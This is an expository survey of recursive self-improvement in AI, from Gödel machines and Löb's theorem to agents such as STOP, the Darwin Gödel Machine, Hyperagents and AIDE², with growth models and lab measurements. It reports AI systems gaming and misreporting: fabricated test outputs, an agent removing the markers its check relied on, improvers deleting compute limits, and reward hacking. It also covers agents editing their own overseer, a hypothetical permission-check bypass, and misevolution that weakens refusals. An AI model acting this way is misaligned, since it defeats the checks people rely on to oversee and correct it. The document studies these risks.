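Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that would be allowed to rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function u, such as the total reward the machine can expect over its remaining lifetime. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites together with attempted proofs. The machine carries out a rewrite once it has proved that

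$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep the current code and go on searching})$$

The right-hand side of the inequality covers every better rewrite the searcher might find later. If waiting for one of those were better, the inequality would be false. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal and that the machine cannot get stuck on a change that looks good only in the short term. This holds relative to the axioms and the utility function, and only if the axioms are consistent. The machine may replace its utility function, but only after proving that doing so is better according to the old one.

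Some rewrites would be easy to prove useful. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes a negligible time to install. The proof only has to show that making the change has higher utility than not making it, without calculating either utility exactly.

### Why the proofs are out of reach

Most changes to a modern AI agent are harder to prove useful than that speed-up. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) considers giving a coding agent another tool, such as one that runs tests. A tool designed for one setup can confuse an agent in another, even if adding it seems like an obvious improvement. Proving that the tool would help requires axioms about the tasks the agent will receive and about how a neural network with billions of weights will respond to the tool, and nobody knows how to write those. A Gödel machine could in principle prove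 that an experiment was worth running, but it would still need axioms about the likely results.

Finding a proof is also extremely slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries out small programs that write proofs, and in the simplest version it gives longer programs less time. If there are 50 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10³⁴ of the time. A computer that carries out a billion steps a second would need roughly 20 million times the age of the universe to give that program a single step. Schmidhuber shows that the search has the best possible order of complexity, but that measure ignores constant factors such as this one. The machine could rewrite its searcher to make it faster, but it would first have to find a proof that the rewrite was useful.

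Some useful rewrites cannot be proved useful, because any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber argues that this matters little, since people cannot do much either where no proof exists. But engineers regularly adopt changes they have only tested, and many turn out well.

### Löb's theorem

A system that accepts only proofs has a further problem when it has to trust the proofs of its successors. Let T be a formal theory that includes basic arithmetic, and let □φ stand for "T proves φ". The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that

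$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

where ⊢ means "proves". One would expect T to be able to establish, for any statement at all, that if T proves it then it is true. Löb's theorem rules this out for a consistent T, which can establish it only for statements that it can prove anyway. When φ is the false statement 0 = 1, the theorem gives Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

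Suppose a packing system could build a faster successor that adopts any rule it can prove, in T, never overfills a bin. The system would first need to show that whenever the successor proves a rule safe, the rule really is safe. By Löb's theorem, the system can show this for a given rule only if it can already prove that rule safe. It would therefore have to check every rule the successor might adopt, which would leave little point in building the successor.

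A system can prove that a successor's reasoning is sound if the successor uses a weaker theory, but then each generation has to use a weaker theory than the one before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this difficulty in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. It does not prevent rewrites that require no trust in later proofs, such as switching to code that has been proven to give the same output in half the time. Systems that rely on tests instead of proofs avoid the obstacle, but they will sometimes adopt a change that makes them worse.

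### STOP: an improver that improves itself

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces how practical systems moved from proofs to tests once language models could write usable code. In an early example, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program called the seed improver. It takes a solution to some task, asks a language model for better versions, scores them and returns the best. The improver is itself a program, so it can also be given its own code to improve. Its score is then the average quality of the solutions it produces:

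$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\,\in\, D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big)$$

Here I is the improver, L is the language model, and D is a set of tasks, each with a scoring function u and a starting solution s. In each round, the current improver rewrites its own code to raise this score, and the new version carries out the next round.

The main task was to find a hidden pattern in ten-bit strings. Each string's label depends on whether certain positions contain an odd number of 1s, and the program must work out which positions matter even though some labels are wrong. Average performance on new instances rose over the first few rounds with GPT-4, but the same loop made performance worse with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

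The improvers GPT-4 wrote used established search techniques, such as genetic algorithms. Zelikman and colleagues tested one of the better improvers, unchanged, on five other tasks. It beat the seed improver on all five, though by very different margins. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on random SAT formulas, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem of assigning facilities to locations.

The researchers first wrote the limits on computation into the improver's prompt, but the system could rewrite that prompt, and later versions deleted the limits. The researchers then described the limits alongside the scoring function, outside the improver's code, much as Lenat had moved part of EURISKO to where the program could not change it.

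### A coding agent that edits itself

STOP worked on small algorithmic problems. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built an agent that could do ordinary software work, such as opening files and running commands, and let it work on its own code. In each round, the best agent so far reads the records of earlier versions, chooses an improvement and writes it. The new version then takes a set of benchmarks. The agent's utility on a problem is

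$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{\text{cost}}{\$10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{\text{time}}{300\text{ s}}\right)\right)$$

where p is the benchmark score from 0 to 1. If the agent runs out of time, its utility is halved.

This formula rewards efficiency heavily. An agent that gives up immediately, at no cost, gets 0.5 for the problem, about the same as an agent that solves it for $10 in just under five minutes. Robeyns and colleagues do not report that any version exploited this, but a search that ranked agents only by U would not favor the second agent.

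Fifteen rounds cost about $7,000. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real problems in open-source Python projects, the share solved rose from 17% to 53%. The 53% is the best score among 16 versions tested on the same 50 tasks, so it is probably somewhat too high. Results varied a lot between rounds; for example, the version just before the best one solved only 27%. But six of the last seven versions solved at least 44%, so most of the gain is probably real.

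Part of the improvement came from working faster. The first agent could edit a file only by overwriting all of it, which was a serious handicap with a five-minute limit, and later versions wrote themselves better editing tools. The agent improved little on difficult mathematics and science questions. It mostly passed these to a reasoning model that already did well on its own, and some of the added steps may have interfered with that model's reasoning.

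### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Like AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine does not always build on the best version so far. It keeps an archive of agents, including many that score worse than their parents, and repeats these steps:

1. *Choose a parent.* The system draws an agent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. *Propose a change.* A language model reads the logs of the parent's benchmark runs and describes one feature to add.
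3. *Make the change.* The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
4. *Test the child.* The child attempts 10 coding tasks, and if it does well enough it goes on to a larger set.
5. *Store it.* The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

For a very similar rule in *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues give the exact weight of each agent in the draw:

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-m)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

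where α is the agent's score, m is the average of the three best scores in the archive, and n is the number of its children that run. Suppose m is 0.45. An agent that scores 0.50 and has nine children gets a weight of 0.06, while an agent that scores 0.40 and has none gets 0.38. The weaker agent is therefore about six times as likely to become the next parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, made the changes. A run on SWE-bench Verified took about two weeks and raised the share of tasks solved from 20.0% to 50.0%. The new features included more precise file editing and a step that makes several attempts and has a model choose the best. Two of the final agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents.

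On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The true gain was thus about two-thirds of the gain on the search tasks.

The proposals in step 2 also drew on information that the agent did not have while it worked. According to *Hyperagents*, the model that wrote the proposals for SWE-bench saw the benchmark's private tests and their results, but was instructed to suggest only general improvements. Tests on other benchmarks are therefore especially important. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. The agent evolved on Polyglot showed a much smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%. The changes also helped a different model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced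 the original model, the starting agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

### Tests that never ran

The model behind these agents sometimes made up its tool use when its input was very long. In one case, without running anything, it wrote out a test command, an output in which all six tests passed, and an explanation of what each had checked.

Zhang and colleagues tried to correct this fault with the Darwin Gödel Machine. They had the agent's code add markers to the log whenever it really used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating tool use. An agent could score up to 2 points for avoiding such imitation and using its tools properly. The researchers hid the checking functions from the agents because cheating had been more common when the functions were visible.

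After 150 rounds, one agent had scored 1.67 out of 2.0 by honest means, such as deleting invented tool output from the model's replies. Another had scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes to the original code. It had ignored explicit instructions and removed the markers the check relied on, so the check could not detect made-up results, which the model could still produce. Hiding the checking functions did not prevent this because the agent's own code produced the markers.

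### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses coding skill both to solve benchmark tasks and to edit its own code, so an agent that gets better at the benchmark is probably also better at editing itself. This would not hold for a system that writes poetry, because writing better poems does not make it a better programmer. People wrote the procedure that proposes changes, and no agent could alter it.

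In *Hyperagents*, both the task agent, which solves tasks, and the meta agent, which proposes changes, are editable. The meta agent's first instruction was only to modify any part of the code. *Hyperagents* retains the archive. Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and reported the median score on held-out tasks.

| Method | Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | Designing rewards for a simulated robot |
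|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The starting score of 0.0 for papers makes the improvement look larger than it was, because the first agent did not give its answers in the required format and part of the gain came from learning to do that. The margin over the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant, but Hyperagents did not need adapting by hand, which was the purpose of the design. On the full Polyglot benchmark, its score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to that of the original system.

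Some of the changes were to the improvement process itself. The hyperagents added code to track scores across versions and a memory for notes on what had worked. According to one note, a recent change had gone too far, because the agent was now accepting 94% of papers and its accuracy had fallen to 52%. The next revision made the acceptance criteria stricter.

Other systems vary the same basic design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which selects agents for further development based partly on their descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools during a task.

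### AIDE²: two loops

AIDE², from the company Weco AI, applies the idea to agents that do AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as two nested loops.

In the inner loop, a research agent improves the code for a given task. It proposes a version, receives a public score and tries again until it has spent a fixed dollar budget, which covers both its language model use and running its code. The agent then submits one version, which the system scores on hidden data. The tasks include machine-learning engineering, heuristics for problems like those in programming contests, and harnesses for other agents.

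The outer loop treats the research agent's own code as the thing to improve. Its score is the grade

$$g(a) = \frac{r(\hat{x}_1) + r(\hat{x}_2) + \dots + r(\hat{x}_T)}{T}$$

where T is the number of tasks, x̂ₜ is the version that agent a submits for task t, and the function r gives its score on the hidden data. In practice, the agent attempts each task several times and the system averages the scores. At each step, an outer agent reads the earlier agents and their grades and rewrites the best one so far. The rewrite replaces that agent only if it gets a higher grade. The inner agent's method for choosing which solution to work on was open to change, but this acceptance rule was not.

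Every candidate has the same budget on each task, so none can win by using more resources. Keeping the public score separate from the grade also affected which rewrites the system accepted. About a quarter of the working rewrites it rejected had beaten the current best agent on public scores but not on hidden ones.

The outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the inner agents on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. The first inner agent was a simplified version of AIDE, an earlier research agent. Weco's staff had developed the outer agent over two years for use in the company's products, and it also served as the human-engineered baseline. It proposed every rewrite in the main run, and each improved inner agent became the code for the outer agent to edit next. Because the improved agents did not do this editing themselves, the run was not recursive self-improvement by the definition given earlier,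 and it did not test whether they would do it better than the outer agent.

### Eight days and seven accepted rewrites

The main run lasted eight days without human intervention. The outer agent made 99 proposals, and the system accepted seven of them, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while the human-engineered agent scored 0.749. Two other complete runs also improved their agents, but with only two and four accepted rewrites.

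The final grade of 0.778 is the highest of many noisy measurements. A rewrite that gets a high grade by luck becomes the starting point for everything that follows. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested four agents on benchmarks not used in the run. The ranges are one standard error.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Final agent, from step 85 | Human-engineered agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
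| ALE-Bench, contest performance | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench, percentile from 0 to 1 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench, improvement | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2, gain in forecasting skill | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four evaluations. Its lead over the human-engineered agent is clear only on ALE-Bench, where the starting agent was already about as good as the human-engineered one. The final and human-engineered agents are practically tied on FML-Bench, and the gap between them on MLE-Bench is about as large as the uncertainty. The weather result shows a large difference, but it comes from one task with three attempts per agent. Both discovered agents found the same kind of improvement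 in all three attempts, while each of the other two found a comparable one at most once.

The gains extended beyond Gemini 3 Flash. With a larger budget on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in the final harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 in the starting one. Some runs in the starting harness had ended early because the prompts exceeded the model's context window. On MLE-Bench, the new harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance.

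### What the rewrites changed

The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution and put its full history into most of its prompts. The final agent divides its attempts among five strategies, such as making cautious changes or rewriting aggressively. It favours the strategies that have done well but still uses the others. Every five steps, it also tries a different strategy on its best solution. It replaces the full history with a short summary, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times smaller by the end of a typical run. This lowers the cost of each prompt, so the same budget can pay for more attempts.

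Not all of the new code is useful. One rule was supposed to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck. It penalized solutions far from the median of the best ones, but the penalty never changed the solutions' order, so it did not affect any choice in the held-out runs. Srikanth and colleagues say that the discovered agents are hard to interpret and that it is unclear which parts produce the gains.

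Another rewrite affected the evaluation. The scoring script for one task crashed if a single test case failed, and the final agent contains a patch that prevents this. The patch was sensible, but it means that code under the system's control changed how part of the hidden scoring worked. Some of the rise in the grade may come from the patch rather than from better research. The four outside benchmarks do not have this problem.

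Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking on GPU kernels, which were not used for selection. They tested 38 pairs of a kernel and a model trained with it. A pair counted as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster when tested on its own but crashed or lost over half of that gain during actual training. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% at the end. The human-engineered agent's rate was 39%.

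The number of combinations fell from 21 to 12, only three fewer than for the human-engineered agent. As in the earlier kernel study, the measure does not distinguish deliberate cheating from a speed-up that does not carry over. The final agent's prompts include reminders that hidden data will decide the score and that the model should prefer robust solutions. These may have helped, but the researchers did not establish which rewrite caused the fall.

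### What each system could not change

Nobody approved individual rewrites during the runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and AIDE², but people had decided beforehand what each system could access.

| System | What it could change | What people kept fixed |
|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Its heuristics, including those that wrote other heuristics | A small protected part of the code |
| Gödel machine | All its software, including its axioms and utility function | The hardware at the start, and the requirement to prove the first rewrite useful |
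| STOP | The improver program | Model weights, tasks, scoring function, number of rounds |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | The agent's whole code, including its prompts and tools | Model weights, utility formula, the rule that the best agent makes the next change |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Model weights, benchmarks, archive rules, the procedure for proposing changes |
| Hyperagents | The code of the task agent and the meta agent | Model weights, tasks, evaluator, number of rounds and, in the main experiments, parent selection |
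| AIDE² | The inner agent's code | The weights of both models, the outer agent, tasks, budgets, acceptance rule |

None of the five systems built on language models retrained its model. Zhang and colleagues wanted agents that could eventually rewrite their own training programs, but left this out of the Darwin Gödel Machine because of the cost and complexity.

The code that a system can edit may also include the tools people use to monitor it. Robeyns and colleagues gave their agent an overseer, a second language model that checks the agent's progress every 30 seconds and can stop it if it gets stuck or strays from its task. The agent could edit the overseer's code as part of improving its own.

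## Whether self-improvement speeds itself up

The seven rewrites that AIDE² accepted in its main run made its research agent better, but they came no faster towards the end. Three claims about such systems are easy to confuse: that a system got better, that it improved itself repeatedly, and that each version makes the next improvement faster than the last version did. A before-and-after test on new tasks can show that a system got better, and a record of several accepted changes can show that it did so repeatedly, but neither shows a speed-up. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese introduction to the subject, finds public evidence of lasting improvements and closed loops, but not enough evidence that improved systems are better at making further improvements.

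Testing for a speed-up requires having an old improver and a new one each start from the same agent and work on the same tasks with the same budget. The agent has to be the same because a weak agent is usually easier to improve than a strong one. Each improver also needs several runs, since a single run may be lucky. If the new improver does better on unseen tasks, it is a better improver. For progress to accelerate, its advantage must also outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

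### A simple growth model

Let A be a system's capability and R the total amount of research that has gone into it so far. Suppose that

$$A = R^{\,r}, \qquad \text{research per year} \propto A$$

The exponent r describes how much capability grows as research accumulates. The second relation assumes that the system does the research itself, so a system that is twice as capable works twice as fast.

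To double A, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The amount of research needed for each doubling grows by the same factor, while the research goes twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the model gives these times:

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 4 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
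| 0.5 | 2 times | 15 years | 1,023 years |
| 1 | the same | 4 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3.4 years | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 2.6 years | 3.3 years |

With r = 0.5, the system keeps improving itself forever, but more and more slowly. If r is 2 instead, it can complete any number of doublings within about 3.4 years. No real system can become infinitely capable, so the model must become inaccurate before then.

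### Estimates of r

Nicholas Bloom and three other economists documented the growing effort that research requires in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), which Srikanth and colleagues cite as a reason to make research agents more efficient. Keeping up the historical growth in the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Such an increase can occur whether r is above or below 1. Chip density grew by about 35% a year over this period and research effort by only about 7%, and in the growth model the ratio of these rates gives an r of about 5. For the US economy as a whole, the paper's figures imply an r of about 0.3.

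For AI software, A usually means efficiency, so one doubling means reaching the same performance with half the computing power. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the evidence in 2025 for the research organization Forethought and concluded that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. In a later Forethought model, Davidson and Tom Houlden used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. If r is 0.4, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and if r is 3.6, it takes 0.6 times as long. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that r was a little below 1 for the chess program Stockfish. The estimates are uncertain partly because AI companies added researchers and computing power at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much progress came from each.

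### Computing power and testing

The model assumes that a system twice as capable does research twice as fast. This assumption fails if the research depends on experiments and the computing power for them stays the same. Suppose that doubling A speeds up research by a factor of only 2^α, with α between 0 and 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − α) times as long as the last. With r = 1.2 and α = 0.5, each doubling takes 1.26 times as long, so progress slows down even though r is above 1. With that α, r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate.

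Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure how well extra research labour can replace computing power, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Labour could replace computing power fairly well in one version of their analysis, but not in another that accounted for experiments having to grow with the largest models. It was not clear from the data which version was right.

Computing power seems to be scarce at OpenAI. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August, security restrictions made its Astra models harder to use in experiments. Within a week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning with these models fell by 59%, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting. But better judgement about which experiments to run can make limited computing power go further,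 as Claude Opus 5.5's judgement did in the *TasteVal* tests.

The computer scientist Peter Bentley raised a related objection in *The Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He argued that a program does not become more intelligent just by modifying itself, because it also needs suitable challenges and thorough testing, and that more intelligent systems take longer to test. In AIDE², evaluating a rewrite already cost much more than proposing it. Bentley's objection is weaker where tests are quick and exact, as for matrix multiplication schemes, and strongest for general-purpose AI systems, whose faults may appear only after long and varied work.

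### Direct comparisons of improvers

Srikanth and colleagues ran the kind of experiment described above, which they called the ignition test. They had two outer agents further improve the agent that AIDE² had discovered by step 47. One was the discovered agent itself, and the other was the human-engineered agent that had driven the original run. Each worked for 50 steps in three separate runs.

The average final grades were 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the human-engineered one. The discovered agent reached its final range after about 20 steps and the human-engineered one after about 40. This might mean that the discovered agent improves agents faster, but the runs varied too much for Srikanth and colleagues to conclude that from three runs of each. The six runs had already covered 300 steps, three times as many as the main run. A firmer answer would require more runs and outside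 tests of every final agent, which they judged too expensive.

Zhang and colleagues obtained a clearer result with Hyperagents. They took meta agents, the parts that propose changes, from earlier runs on paper review and robot rewards and used them to improve an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The meta agents could not change during this test. For comparison, the researchers also tested the original meta agent and transferred the task agent separately. The gains below are medians on a scale from 0 to 1.

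| Taken from the earlier runs | Gain after 50 rounds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both parts | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

The evolved meta agent was therefore a much better improver than the original, even in a field it had not worked on. The size of the gain is harder to interpret because the original task agent again scored zero due to the format of its answers. An improver that had learned to fix such problems could gain a lot from one early repair.

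In a longer test, the meta agents could change. After 200 rounds, runs that began with the evolved agents reached 0.640 and runs that began with the original ones reached 0.610, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evolved agents seem to have had an early advantage that the original ones could mostly make up. Gains were also smaller when the starting point was stronger. When Zhang and colleagues used an evolved meta agent to improve a good human-designed grader, its accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601. They say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

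### Improving how models are trained

AIDE² and Hyperagents left their language models unchanged, but AlphaEvolve was used to speed up the training of Gemini, the model it runs on. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve sped up an important matrix multiplication kernel by 23% on average, which cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had accounted for only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that.

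The optimization shortened Gemini's training run by 1% and took days, where engineers had previously needed months. The process would speed itself up only if the next Gemini made AlphaEvolve better at finding further savings, and a shorter training run does not do that by itself. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains as moderate and say that each cycle takes months.

A change to the learning algorithm could matter more, since every later training run could use it. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in *AI4AI-Bench* whether agents can make such changes. They collected ten research projects, each with a different kind of training or model-editing algorithm. An agent had four hours on one graphics processor to improve a project's code, with a quick test to guide it. The researchers then ran the code again from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model with an evaluator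 the agent could not use.

On the benchmark's scale, 0 is a model that has learned nothing useful, 0.1 is the project's original algorithm and 1 is a perfect score. The average over 290 attempts was 0.166, and 124 attempts did worse than the original algorithm. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, which is about 17% of the way from the original algorithm to a perfect score. That percentage understates the improvement because a perfect score is often impossible. On one task, it would require predicting every word of a text with certainty. The benchmark has no human baseline, so the scores don't show whether a person would have done better in four hours.

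Chi and colleagues had a language model classify 263 submissions by the kind of change the agents made. In 141, the agents changed only how the training was run, such as by adjusting the learning rate or training for longer. The other 122 changed how the model learned, such as the error it was trained to reduce or the examples it learned from. Submissions that changed how the model learned scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Stronger systems made such changes more often, so some of the difference is probably due to the systems themselves. When agents had more time to reason, the share of submissions that changed how the model learned rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 64% at the highest, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

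Some of the most successful changes would be of little use to the next AI system. The original code for one puzzle task used reinforcement learning. Several agents got perfect scores by instead generating boards, working out the best moves and training the model to copy them. This method works only when a program can already solve the puzzle, yet it accounts for much of Claude Opus 5's lead over the original algorithms. Without that task, Opus 5's average falls from 0.250 to about 0.205. The benchmark dates from August, and newer models may do better.

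AI systems now also carry out whole training jobs. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in July, handled the later training of a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from fairly loose instructions. An OpenAI researcher said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work. Luna is cheaper than Sol and worse at AI research, so Sol was not building a better successor.

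### What Anthropic measures

AI companies can observe AI-assisted research on a much larger scale than any benchmark. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the amount of code and not its value. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, since developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

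Another test comes closer to comparing how well different models improve AI systems. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how inefficient the starting code was and does not mean that real training runs became 52 times faster. But both models started with the same code, so the comparison is strong evidence that newer models are better at this kind of improvement. It does not show how much earlier models contributed to that progress, because people and additional computing power also helped produce Mythos Preview.

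Anthropic also tested research judgement by asking models to choose the next step at 129 points in real working sessions, selected because the researcher had then taken an unhelpful detour. A Claude model that could see how each session had turned out compared the choices. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's choice to the researcher's 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. At another 127 points, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' choices only about 20% of the time.

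Anthropic argues that even if Claude never develops good research judgement, automating the rest of the work would still make progress compound. But the steps that remain slow limit the overall gain (Amdahl's law). If 90% of the work becomes ten times as fast and the other 10% stays the same, the whole project becomes 5.3 times as fast. Even if the 90% took no time, the project would be only ten times as fast. Automation therefore produces a large gain once, and further acceleration requires the slow part to keep shrinking. Anthropic has already found that human code review has become a bottleneck.

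### What OpenAI measures

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) introduced the RSI (recursive self-improvement) Index, a score that combines tests of skills used in AI research. The table gives the published scores in per cent. Its test descriptions are from a later OpenAI document, as quoted by thezvi.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why OpenAI experiments failed | 50.0 | 50.8 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
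| KernelGen 1P | Write a faster kernel for an OpenAI chip | 29.3 | 22.4 | 49.2 | 61.1 |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model to a set accuracy in less time | 2.65 | 1.66 | 14.5 | 9.69 |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained model through further training | 38.8 | 29.6 | 51.5 | 50.3 |
| RSI Index | Combined score | 41.7 | 41.9 | 56.3 | 57.9 |

The index measures how well a model does some of the work of AI research. A score of 57.9% does not mean that Sol is 57.9% of the way to recursive self-improvement. The score is also not a simple average of the four tests, which would be 47.3% for Sol. GPT-5.5 beats Luna on three of the four tests but scores slightly lower on the index. Huxiu points out that OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula, so outsiders cannot explain the difference.

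OpenAI also classifies models by their capacity for self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), no model in that family reached the High threshold. The 2025 version of OpenAI's rules defined a High model as one that helps as much as if every researcher had a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first publicly released model above the threshold.

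OpenAI's September figures describe how its own researchers use agents. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. This measures running time, not useful results. Experiments per researcher also reached a record, but the company's computing power had grown too. Over the previous six months, people still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what agents wrote. OpenAI says that research as a whole is probably not speeding up as much as these figures are rising.

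The evidence that AI progress has sped up is stronger than the evidence that AI systems caused the speedup. Anthropic cites measurements by METR, an independent evaluator, of the length of tasks that models complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. This length used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four. In the growth model, an r above 1 would produce shorter doubling times. But the model assumes that research effort grows only because the systems get better, while AI companies were also adding staff and computing power. To work out how much of the acceleration came from AI, researchers would need a good estimate of what the same companies would have achieved without AI's help.

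## How risk changes when people no longer approve each change

Self-improvement can become riskier without speeding up, because even a system that adopts one rewrite a week can accumulate faults if nobody reviews the rewrites. Human reviewers and automatic acceptance rules can both let harmful changes through. The added risk of autonomous self-improvement over the supervised kind depends on which harmful changes a person would notice but the rule would accept.

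Pu and colleagues distinguish between results from recursively self-improving systems, results from related systems (such as agents that only store memories), and untested arguments. In six studies of recursively self-improving systems, which reuse a revised improvement procedure, they found little direct evidence about whether safety constraints held or people could still intervene, and much more about capability. Most of the evidence on safety therefore comes from related systems.

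### Faults that later versions inherit

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, compare two coding agents that both bypass a permission check to finish a repair. One keeps no record of the trick. In the other, the fault can spread:

1. The evaluator checks only whether the repair works, so the agent gets a high score.
2. The agent saves the trick as a general repair skill, without noting when it was acceptable.
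3. Later tasks use the skill, including tasks where the agent has no permission to skip the check.
4. A new model trains on records of this work and learns the trick, so deleting the skill no longer removes it.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether ordinary adaptation can weaken an agent's safety, an effect they call *misevolution*. In one experiment, a coding agent built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and saved strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its prompt.

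| Response to harmful requests | Without saved strategies | With saved strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Agent refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% |

In the remaining 25% of cases with saved strategies, the agent neither refused nor produced a successful attack. The model's weights did not change, so the added text alone made the difference. The comparison does not show whether the strategies' content mattered or whether filling the prompt with any coding advice would have had the same effect.

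Training can also weaken safety. Shao and colleagues trained two small models for 200 steps on coding tasks the models set themselves, and found that safety, measured every 10 steps, declined gradually. A separate agent that chose its own computer-use tasks stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites. Agents that made their own tools created and reused ones with possible vulnerabilities in over 76% of cases. When agents looked for tools online, they failed to reject malicious ones nearly 93% of the time. These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so current rates may differ.

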